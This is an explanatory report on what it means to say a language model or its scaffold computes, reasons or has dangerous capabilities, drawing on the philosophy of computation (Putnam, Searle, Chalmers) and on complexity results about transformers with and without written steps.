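# Whether an AI model and its scaffold compute, reason or have dangerous capabilities

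## The three claims and what makes an attribution firm

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. People who build, study and regulate such models make three sorts of claim about them: that a model computes something, that it reasons, and that it can do something dangerous. All three are attributions, meaning claims that a thing has a certain property. So are "this bag of flour weighs two kilograms" and "this glass is fragile", which hardly anyone disputes. Philosophers do dispute whether computing is a fact about a physical object in the way that its mass is, and similar doubts arise over reasoning and capabilities. How serious the doubts are depends partly on which object the claim is about, and this can be unclear because a language model in use is made up of several parts.

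### What the claims are about

Strictly speaking, the model is the trained network alone. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change when the model is used. The network takes a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or single digits) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. One run of the network, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

A forward pass yields at most one token. Separate software builds a sentence by repeatedly picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the network again. This process is called the sampling loop. The context is everything in the sequence at a given moment, including the instructions, the user's question and the text so far. Since the weights never change, only the context differs from one pass to the next.

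The scaffold is the software around the model that builds its inputs, keeps its memory, runs its tools and calls it again. A tool is an outside program, such as a calculator or a search engine, that the scaffold runs when the model's output calls for it. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, states that a model has no memory between calls and can only output a request to use a tool, which other software must carry out.

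People use "harness" and "scaffold" inconsistently. One of the Hugging Face glossary's writers asked people at a conference what the terms meant and got differing explanations. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory handling, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also uses "harness" for the whole layer around the model. This report uses "scaffold" for that whole layer.

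A deployed system is the model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions and safeguards, as someone uses it. The nearest official definition is from the US standards agency NIST, whose *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says an agent system has at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. NIST also asks how security risks vary with the scaffold, tools, hosting, use case and method of deployment, all of which can differ between systems that use the same model.

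The term "forward pass" can still cover everything a model does before the next token, but it does not mean a fixed amount of computation across models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) relayed a claim by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of September 2026, uses "recurrent depth", passing data through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out that reused layers add hidden computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation before each token is not much greater than GPT-4's.

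### Computing, reasoning and being able to do harm

The claim that a system computes means that its physical processes match some abstract function or procedure, such as multiplication. The claim can be weak (the system produces the right outputs) or strong (it produces them using a particular algorithm).

To say that a system reasons is to say, roughly, that it gets from question to answer through intermediate steps that depend on one another. People make this claim even when no steps are visible. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* uses success at maths problems without chain of thought (the written working that models often produce before an answer) as a proxy for "opaque reasoning ability". Rohan Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, told models to give the answer as their first token and asked, for instance, for the most famous physicist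 whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used in sake. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in none. Subramani calls this hidden serial reasoning, though he grants that Astra may reach some answers without going through every step.

A claim of dangerous capability is about what a system would succeed at if someone directed it at a harmful task. The trade outlet Forkast reported, citing OpenAI's documentation, that Astra is the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The reported grounds were that Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in well-protected systems without human guidance. This rating does not establish whether Astra has ever attacked anyone, or would.

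One of these claims can be true while another is false. A pocket calculator computes, but nobody says it reasons. A program that only looked up working attacks in a list would be dangerous without reasoning, and a system that reasoned well about chess might be harmless. So it is a mistake to conclude, without further argument, that a model cannot reason because it "only computes" or cannot be dangerous because it "doesn't really reason".

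### One multiplication, done three ways

Suppose a user asks for 1,234 × 5,678. The answer is 7,006,652, and a system might arrive at it in any of three ways.

The model might answer at once, with no working between question and answer. Researchers often call this answering in a single forward pass, although an answer several tokens long takes several passes. Answering this way is hard because all the arithmetic has to happen in the network's internal activations. The thousands digit alone, a 6, comes from adding four products of digits (20 + 18 + 14 + 8) to a carry of 6 from the columns on its right. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of the type behind today's language models on products of this size. Ordinary training on questions and answers left accuracy below 1%, and a larger network did no better. When the training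 examples included written steps that the researchers gradually removed, a network learned to answer at once with 100% accuracy.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, got a similar jump from a more trivial change, adding spaces between the digits. Their network scored 1% without spaces (a single training run) and 89% with them (the best of three runs).

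Someone watching a model answer this way might say it computes the product. A sceptic might say it has memorised many examples and interpolates between them. Someone who counts hidden steps as reasoning might say it reasons.

The second way is to write out the working. The model outputs 1,234 × 8 = 9,872, then 1,234 × 70 = 86,380, and so on, keeping a running total, and the sampling loop feeds each line back in as context for the next. Satariyan and colleagues got their network to 100% accuracy with written steps, but set that version aside because the computation is in the output and there is "nothing left to find inside the network". "It reasons" is the most natural description here, since the text looks like a person's reasoning. But "the model computes the product" is now less clear, because the model relies on the written text for part of what its activations did before.

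In the third case, the model outputs a request for a calculator. The scaffold runs the calculator and puts the result into the context, and the model copies it into its output. It seems fine to say that the deployed system multiplies, but wrong, or at least generous, to say that the model does. One could still say that the model reasoned its way to using a calculator.

The user sees the same seven digits whichever way the system produced them. In an informal check, *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) gave dozens of models seven multiplications, including 1,234 × 5,678, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. This is decent evidence that you can get correct products out of these systems. It is little evidence of which of the three ways produced them, because the check did not rule out written steps, and Bai and colleagues note that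 commercial models which succeed at such products may be relying on tools. A model's own account doesn't settle the question either. In the 2025 round, sanand0 found that DeepSeek V3 cited a "reliable computational tool" that it had made up.

The same three cases arise for multiplication and for a dangerous task, such as finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software. The model might name the flaw immediately, work towards it over pages of text, or get it from a scanning program that the scaffold runs. "This AI can find unknown flaws" could mean any of the three.

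### Four ordinary physical claims

Attributions of mass are unusually firm, even among ordinary physical attributions, so a comparison with mass alone doesn't show that claims about AI are less firm than physical claims in general.

A bag of flour has a mass of two kilograms whoever looks at it and from wherever. ("Weighs" is loose: on the Moon the bag would press on a scale with about a sixth of the force, and its mass would be the same.)

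Velocity, by contrast, depends on the frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is moving at 0 km/h relative to the seat and 200 km/h relative to the track, and neither figure is more real than the other. But the speed in a given frame is not a matter of opinion. Two people who state which frames they are using can convert each other's figures and agree.

Temperature is objective in another way. It describes a huge number of molecules with one number. A single molecule has no temperature, and many different arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. Saying that a cup of tea is at 60 °C leaves out almost everything about the tea, but it still lets us predict which way heat will flow between the cup and a hand.

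Fragility belongs to a class of properties that philosophers call dispositions. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), this kind of property is puzzling because fragility seems to be a perfectly real similarity between glasses and china cups, yet it concerns only what would happen to them. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) takes the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick's rules of thumb for spotting dispositions and applies them to a glass. Fragility has a characteristic result (the glass breaks) and a particular trigger (a blow). A "would" statement is typically true of the fragile thing, such as "if someone dropped the glass, it would break". People can also describe the property as "the disposition to" do something. *Extended Intelligence* finds all of these marks in the word "intelligence" as people commonly use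 it.

So an attribution can need a frame, leave out most of the detail, or concern events that never happen, and still be an ordinary, uncontroversial physical claim. Showing that the claim "this model reasons" has one of these features is therefore not enough to discredit it.

### Four tests

These four kinds of claim share features that make people willing to rely on them. An attribution is firm if it is false of most things, if competent observers agree on it once they have stated the frame, if it holds for cases that did not occur, and if independent methods of checking it agree. This definition is this reference's own, though it borrows from arguments about computation and dispositions. A claim can meet some of these conditions and fail others, or meet one only partly. Firmness also differs from truth, since a true claim can be too vague to meet the conditions.

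To be firm, an attribution must be **false of most things**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* remarks that anyone who paid for a computer and got an ordinary rock should want the money back. If every sufficiently complex object performed every computation, "this system computes" would be true of the rock too, and wouldn't help the buyer tell it from a computer. Fragility passes this test because hammers, pillows and coins aren't fragile. Having a mass of two kilograms also passes, since most objects have some other mass. "Has some mass or other" fails because it is true of every ordinary object, so the test has to be applied to the specific claim someone is making.

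**People can agree once the frame is stated.** Two people with decent scales will agree about the flour's weight. Fragility takes more care because the word leaves its conditions unstated. Striking is clearly a trigger, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether twisting and shaking are, and whether a house of cards that collapses has shown fragility. It also describes a glass that would survive a blow because it is wrapped in packing material. Philosophers disagree about whether the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck, and the answer depends on how to analyse dispositions in general. For practical purposes, a specific description such as "would break if dropped, unwrapped, from one metre onto a stone floor" leaves little to argue over.

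For the multiplication, the frame would have to specify whether the model may write out steps or use tools, and even how the digits are spaced. The philosopher John Searle raised a challenge on this point when he claimed that what a system computes depends on how an observer interprets it.

**Cases that did not occur.** This test requires facts about what would have happened in other cases. A calculator that multiplies 1,234 by 5,678 correctly would also have given the right answer to a different question, whereas a slip of paper with "1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652" printed on it answers only that one. The test suits fragility, because calling a glass fragile is mostly a claim that it would break easily if struck. It also suits mass, since a two-kilogram bag that has never left the shelf would accelerate at one metre per second squared if a net force of two newtons acted on it. Mumford (1998),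 in *Dispositions*, notes that even fundamental properties such as mass, charge and spin appear to be dispositional. If so, facts about what would happen are not peculiar to glasses or software.

**Independent methods agree.** A balance compares the flour with standard weights. Its mass can also be calculated from how fast the bag oscillates on a spring, which doesn't depend on gravity. When both methods give two kilograms, an error in either one is unlikely to explain the result. But the methods must be able to fail separately. Two scales calibrated with the same faulty weight will agree and both be wrong. For fragility, the direct method is to drop a few glasses from the same batch. Someone who understands glass can also predict the result by examining the material, without breaking anything, because a glass vase is fragile in virtue of its irregular atomic structure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia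 of Philosophy puts it.

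## Establishing that a system computes at all

Multiplication relates numbers to numbers, but a calculator contains only changing voltages. Anyone who claims that the calculator multiplies therefore needs to explain how the voltages connect with the numbers. Philosophers call this connection implementation. A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. But the most natural definition of implementation also fits a rock, which nobody would accept as a computer.

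### Putnam's rock

The natural definition is to map a system's physical states to computational states and check that the physical changes match the computational ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this "simple mapping account" to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. Suppose a computation has a rule that state A leads to state B. On this account, a system implements the computation if there is a mapping under which, whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to A, it next enters one that maps to B, and the same holds for the other rules.

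The computations in this debate are mostly finite-state automata, which are lists of abstract states with rules for which state follows which. One of the simplest alternates between two states, A and B. A flashing lamp implements it, with "on" as A and "off" as B.

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every automaton of this kind, meaning every one without inputs or outputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the argument at length before attacking it. For a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, it goes like this:

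1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages. Let s1 cover all the exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 all those in the second, and so on up to s7. The stages don't overlap, since the rock never repeats a state.
3. Group the stages. Let *a* be the state of being in "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and *b* the state of being in "s2 or s4 or s6". Philosophers call either-or states like these disjunctive.
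4. Label *a* as A and *b* as B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through ABABABA, exactly as the automaton does.

A different automaton needs only a different grouping. The last column of this table makes the same rock implement a cycle of three states.

| Minute from | Rock's state | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | B |
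| 12:02 | s3 | A | C |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | A |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | B |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | C |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | A |

If this is right, claims about computation fail the first test of firmness, since they are true of everything. They also no longer explain anything. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* gives the example of a laptop whose sorting time is proportional to the square of the list's length. The usual explanation is that the laptop runs selection sort, which is slow, and not mergesort, which is faster. But if every object implements every computation, the laptop is running mergesort as well, so the fact that it runs selection sort can't explain why it is slow.

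Many people first object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a real state of the rock. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith turned this objection into a rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that physical states sharing a label must resemble one another physically. Putnam's grouping breaks the rule because nothing about the rock groups s1 with s3 rather than with s2. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he doubts that an objective line separates natural from unnatural states.

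### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with much less machinery. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He argued for the same view in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. (His better-known Chinese room argument is about whether running a program is enough for understanding.)

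Searle made two claims here. The first is that everything implements every program. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably rule this out, for instance by requiring causal relations between the program's states. The second, which he considered much deeper, is that computation depends on an observer. We define carburettors by a physical effect, which limits what they can be made of. We define computers by 0s and 1s, and on Searle's view nothing in physics is a 0 or a 1 until someone treats it as one. He contrasted this with mass and gravity, which exist whether or not anyone is interested in them.

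A good reply to the rock might therefore leave Searle's deeper claim untouched.

### What the rock would have done

Putnam's mapping records a single history of the rock. Chalmers argues that this disqualifies the mapping, because a rule such as "A leads to B" has to hold however the system comes to be in A. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have drifted into states that the mapping doesn't cover. An automaton can also have rules that a given run never uses, such as "C leads to D", and Putnam's construction doesn't assign any physical state to C or D. So the rock matches a record of one run of the automaton, much as the slip of paper with a printed product matches one run of a calculator.

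Chalmers then repairs his opponent's argument by supposing that the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays in whichever of many positions someone sets it to. He suggests that radioactive decay might supply a clock and that marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

Here [2,1] means that the clock is at 2 and the dial is at 1. Suppose that in an automaton A leads to B, B to A, C to D and D to A. With the dial at 1, we can label the rock's successive states [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] as A, B, A and so on. With the dial at 2, we can label [1,2], [2,2], [3,2] as C, D, A and so on. Every rule then holds, even for cases that did not occur, because if the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to D. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Requiring the rules to hold in cases that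 did not occur is therefore not enough, by itself, to exclude the rock from the systems that compute.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong thing to look for. Each is just one or a few unbranching chains of states that end in loops. When an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on both its current state and the input, so a clock that ticks on whatever the input is doesn't implement it.

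Even then, a simple addition gets around the requirement. A system with a dial and a record of every input it has received implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of a device that outputs zero whatever the input, and a second machine that works out at length whether each input is prime, then outputs zero either way. On this definition, the first device implements the second machine's computation once someone adds a dial and a recorder. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive. It also means that a definition in terms of automata with simple inputs can't distinguish a system that works out products from one that looks them up.

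### Looking inside the states

Chalmers's solution is to require internal structure. In his combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of component values, and rules determine each component's next value from the current values and inputs. In long multiplication, the components might be the current digit, the carry and the running total. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. For example, if the carry into the thousands column of 1,234 × 5,678 had been 5 instead of 6, with everything else unchanged, the system would have had to produce a thousands digit of 5 instead of 6.

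Chalmers shows that a fake implementation of a computation would need each component to record the state of all the components at the previous step. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. No rock or other physical object could grow like that for long.

The definition still has problems. Chalmers concedes that an astronomically large fake remains logically possible, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict for ordinary computers, which move data around in memory. Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objects that these automata can perform any computation in a single step. The objection is fair if the aim is to describe an algorithm, because a rule that maps two numbers directly to their product omits the intermediate steps. But the question here is only whether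 rocks multiply, and Chalmers's definition still implies that they don't.

Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends the simple mapping account against these objections. His best point is that no physical device fully meets the demand for counterfactuals. A pocket calculator limited to six digits can't add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, though the algorithm for addition can. If a device can fail on infinitely many inputs and still be a genuine adder, Schweizer sees no principled reason to require more than one correct run on one input. He also credits Mark Bishop, who wrote *Counterfactuals cannot count* in reply to Chalmers, with showing that a mapping of Putnam's kind can cover any finite set of counterfactual cases chosen in advance.

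Even if all of that is true, the calculator differs from the rock in an important way. Someone must work out that 1,234 × 5,678 is 7,006,652 before they can label the rock's states to give that answer. Covering a million products would require working out all million answers first. The calculator's labelling is short, and its designers settled it before anyone knew what users would calculate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that whoever constructs a mapping after the fact does the work that the computer should be doing. Schweizer agrees that after-the-fact mappings are the central issue, but he considers them useless implementations rather than fake ones.

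### Functions and meanings

Other philosophers have tried to exclude the rock by requiring more than a mapping. Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, restricts computation to mechanisms whose parts have functions, in the way a heart has the function of pumping blood. The mechanism's function must be to process its states according to a rule that other materials could follow equally well, and a rock has no parts with such a function.

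The mechanistic account also allows for errors. On this account, a faulty calculator that displays 7,006,651 has miscomputed, whereas on a purely causal account like Chalmers's, it has correctly computed a function other than the intended one. Schweizer likewise points out that nothing can break the laws of physics, so calling something a malfunction always involves a standard other than those laws.

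Mark Sprevak and Oron Shagrir have both defended semantic accounts, on which a system computes only if its states represent something. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir adds that the relation between the system's inputs and outputs must mirror a relation among the things they represent. A shop till would qualify because its states stand for prices, and its output is related to its inputs as the bill is to the prices. Stomachs and hurricanes don't compute, on this view, because their states don't represent anything. Shagrir doubts that functions of Piccinini's sort are what distinguishes systems that compute from those that don't.

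The main objection to semantic accounts is that the mathematical theory of computation doesn't refer to representation. Schweizer notes that someone can follow the rules of a calculation without knowing what the symbols mean. Semantic accounts also risk circularity, because if what a state represents is up to whoever interprets it, then a wall can represent a word processor's files and Searle's argument applies again.

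### One gate, two functions

Curtis-Trudel uses a small electronic device to show how much depends on the labelling. The device has two input wires and one output wire. Its output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Here is its complete behaviour under the two obvious labellings.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V is 1 and 0 V is 0 | If 5 V is 0 and 0 V is 1 |
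|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Function** | | **AND** (1 only if both inputs are 1) | **OR** (1 if at least one input is 1) |

Unlike Putnam's mapping of the rock, both labellings support every relevant counterfactual, because the table covers every combination of inputs. The transitions are causal, the three wires are separate regions, and voltages that share a label are similar. Neither labelling requires knowing the answers in advance. The replies to Putnam therefore don't settle whether the device computes AND or OR. They rule out bad ways of grouping physical states, but AND and OR use the same groups here and differ only in which group is labelled "1". Functions in Piccinini's sense don't obviously help either, since the gate's function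 might be to output 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts, which fits both columns.

So Searle was right that the voltages alone don't determine whether this is an AND gate. There are several possible views on how much that matters.

One way to decide which function a gate computes is to look at what the gate is connected to. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, a post on a philosophy blog, discusses Shagrir's example of a system that links two sensors to a mechanical arm. It is natural to call the system an OR gate if the arm moves when either sensor is stimulated, and an AND gate if the arm moves only when both are. This works well at the edges of a machine, where there are arms, keys and screens, but less well for a gate in the middle of a chip, because reversing the labels on the neighbouring gates too gives another consistent description of the whole circuit. Shagrir thinks content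 has to settle at least some such cases. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* treats content as a "gloss", a way of describing the system, and Shagrir objects that what the system computes would then be partly a gloss as well.

Another approach is to look at **what the labellings have in common**. Under every labelling, one of the four input combinations leads to a different output from the other three. There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. This device can implement only the eight that split the input combinations three to one, even if someone chooses the labels separately for each of the three wires. It can't be an "exclusive or" gate (1 when exactly one input is 1), because that function splits them two and two. The device therefore limits the indeterminacy. The drawback of reporting only the shared structure is that one can no longer say "this gate computes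 AND".

Curtis-Trudel responds by making the labelling part of the claim, so that implementation is a relation between a physical system, a computation and a "labelling scheme". He borrows a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which a pile of playing cards is 52 if you are counting cards and one if you are counting packs. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the conversation makes clear what to count. In engineering, the purpose of the device makes clear which labelling to use. Designers of ordinary digital chips aim for two stable voltage ranges and by convention call the lower one 0, though in some early electronic computers the higher one was 0.

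Curtis-Trudel is willing to grant that the rock implements everything under some labelling, but he thinks those labellings don't help us understand rocks. He also admits that researchers with different schemes may sometimes talk past each other, and that a scheme suited to digital computers might not apply to brains at all.

Schweizer draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same facts. He argues that if a device has even two correct computational descriptions, there is no objective fact about which computation it is "actually" performing. He compares computing to being a table. A piece of wood objectively meets the conditions for being a table or doesn't, but those conditions come from human practices rather than from the wood. This position is reasonable, and it still allows some implementations to be better than others. Schweizer lists what makes one worth having: it runs automatically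 and reliably, handles many inputs, gives answers that weren't built into the mapping, and lets people predict what the machine will do next. A realist would ask for nearly the same things. Once the two sides have settled on a labelling, they will agree about whether a given chip multiplies correctly. Their remaining dispute is whether this is a fact about the chip alone.

### A processor running a language model

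A forward pass consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which a processor multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products. To multiply the row (2, 3) by the column (4, 5), for example, it calculates 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. Suppose, for simplicity, that the processor stores whole numbers as five binary digits, so that 23 is 10111. (Real processors use formats that allow fractions and that round the results.)

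If we swap the labels, as we did with the gate, the stored 10111 becomes 01000, which is 8, and the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 29, 28, 27 and 26. Matrix multiplication would instead give 29 × 27 + 28 × 26, which is 1,511, or 7 if the machine keeps only the last five binary digits. So under the swapped labelling the processor still computes something definite, but it isn't matrix multiplication. The gate was an unusually awkward case because both of its labellings gave a function with a familiar name. For a processor, hardly any simple labelling other than the intended one will make "it multiplies matrices" true.

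The chip's designers chose which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1 before anyone ran a model on the chip, and the software relies on that labelling at every step up to displaying the text. A program that swapped the two when reading the final voltages would output the wrong tokens.

The claim that the *model* multiplies is separate from the claim that the processor does, and it has its own labelling. While a model answers "1,234 × 5,678", the processor multiplies a huge quantity of weights and activations, and 1,234 need not be among them. The processor would also be multiplying if the model were writing a poem. To say that the model computes the product is to read its input and output tokens as decimal numbers and claim that, over some range, the output is the product of the numbers in the input. The model could get the product wrong even if the processor did every matrix multiplication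 correctly.

The claim about the processor, "it multiplies matrices in this number format", does well on all four tests. It is **false of most things**, provided that the labelling comes before the answers and the inputs can vary. "It computes something" does badly on this test. Chalmers accepts that every system implements at least a trivial one-state automaton, so the bare claim is about as informative as saying that an object has some mass. **Competent observers will agree** on the matrix claim once they know the number format. The claim also covers **cases that did not occur**, up to the limits of the format, and Schweizer's calculator shows why the claim should state those limits. Finally, it can be checked by **independent methods**. One engineer can study the circuit design while another runs the chip on random matrices and compares the results with another machine's. These methods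 can fail separately, since studying the design would miss a manufacturing defect and random trials might miss a design flaw that affects rare inputs.

The claim about the model passes the first two tests just as easily. Whether it passes the others depends on the model. Getting seven products right is weak evidence about the millions of other four-digit products, and inspecting the network's internals is much harder than inspecting a circuit diagram.

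Searle is right, then, that a system computes a particular function only under a labelling, whereas it has a mass without one. Computing is more like having a velocity, as the sleeping passenger on the train does. Whether the gate is AND or OR depends on the labelling, but under a given labelling it isn't a matter of opinion. The comparison is imperfect because a frame of reference can be a physical thing, such as the track, whereas a labelling is usually a human convention, and Searle could fairly say that this is what he meant by observer-relative. Labellings are also less interchangeable than frames. Converting a speed relative to the seat into a speed relative to the track requires only the speed of the train, while getting a multiplication table from a labelled rock requires already having the table.

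A precise claim that a system computes has to specify which physical states it is about, how they map to numbers or symbols, and which inputs it covers. For the processor, the claim might be: "With the voltages in these registers read in the manufacturer's number format, the chip returns the product of any two matrices up to this size, rounded to this precision." For the model, it might be: "With its tokens read as decimal numerals, and with no written working or tools, the model returns the correct product for 99% of pairs of four-digit numbers." Unlike "it computes", both claims are specific enough to disprove.

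## Choosing between the model and the whole system as the thing that computes

Someone who claims that a model multiplies "with no written working or tools" is treating the model alone as the thing that computes. Including the text the model writes, or the calculator it calls, can make a false claim true without any change to the weights. For some tasks, computer scientists have proved what each of these systems can compute, given certain assumptions.

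### What one pass can express

Today's language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens in the context in parallel through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position use information from other positions. A longer context adds positions but not layers, so one pass can do a large amount of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before.

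Theorists make this precise by comparing a pass with a circuit of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow up to some fixed power of the input length, and a single gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In the class NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of gates to the longest path. The class P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in at most some fixed power of the input length in steps. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰, and P contains all of NC¹. Most computer scientists believe that each class is larger than the one it contains, but nobody has proved it.

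*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier result that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can only solve problems in TC⁰. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) notes that even multiplying a long list of whole numbers together is in TC⁰, so this limit doesn't explain why ordinary training failed to teach four-digit multiplication to the networks of Bai and colleagues.

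### Five objects and a long list of swaps

Tracking objects as they swap places is a task that probably does exceed the limit. Put objects A to E in positions 1 to 5 and follow these instructions:

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 4 and 2 | C D E B A |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | D C E B A |

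The task is to work out where every item ends up after a list of swaps of any length. Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because the order matters. Reversing the first two swaps would give E B A D C after two steps instead of C B E D A. Merrill and colleagues show that two other tasks contain the same problem: following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move, and working out what a computer program does to its variables.

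A shortcut is to combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which handles 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. But 2,048 swaps take eleven rounds, and a long enough list needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can perform. The problem is in NC¹ because the depth this method needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length. It is also among the hardest problems in NC¹ because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, any other state-tracking task in the class can be converted into tracking five or more objects. If one pass of fixed depth could solve it for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The impossibility result therefore depends on the unproved belief that they differ.

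If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, the next pass needs only the latest arrangement and the next instruction. Five objects have 120 arrangements and there are 10 possible swaps, so each step is one of 1,200 cases, however long the list is. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a transformer with only one or two layers can do this.

He, Fan and colleagues (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026) trained small transformers on a close relative of the swap problem. Each instruction was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Networks that wrote down the running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about what guessing would give (1.7%).

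That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy also fell to chance on adding numbers modulo 60, which a network can express in one pass. The networks may have failed partly because they had never learned to work without their notes. The networks that He and colleagues trained to work without notes are a better test. A two-layer network kept track of about 8 instructions, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110. These networks received the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain these limits.

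A four-layer network tracks the objects by itself when the list has 20 instructions, but for a list of 100, only the network together with the text it writes tracks them.

### Adding written steps and memory

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that how much the written steps add depends on how many there are. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can do whatever a finite-state automaton can, including tracking the swaps. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

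The proofs assume that the network's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the total length of the input and steps. The positive results also need idealised attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, a rule that a position can't attend to itself, and a slightly generalised version of the usual rescaling of activations. The limits don't depend on these last three assumptions. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn that small choices about attention and precision can significantly change what a transformer can express.

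The assumption about precision affects which models the theorem describes. Real models have fixed precision and a fixed context window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that a proof which lets either one grow describes a family of ever larger models, and that people misread it as a fact about one model. They ask what a single fixed model can do when the text outgrows its window. The answer depends on the part of the scaffold that chooses which tokens to show the model next.

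| What the boundary includes | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| One pass | At most TC⁰ |
| A model and written steps in proportion to the input | Everything a finite-state automaton can, and somewhat more |
| A model and written steps up to any fixed power of the input length | Exactly P |
| A fixed model whose scaffold replaces old text with short summaries | At most what a finite-state automaton can |
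| A fixed model whose scaffold adds each new token to the end of a queue and drops the oldest | Whatever a computer can with memory in proportion to the input |
| A fixed model with unlimited memory that it can read and write | Anything computable |

The first three rows follow Merrill and Sabharwal and allow precision to grow, while the last three follow Cui and colleagues and keep it fixed. A system that relies on summarising, a common method in coding assistants, can't even check the addition of binary numbers of unlimited length, because a summary of fixed size can't hold all their digits.

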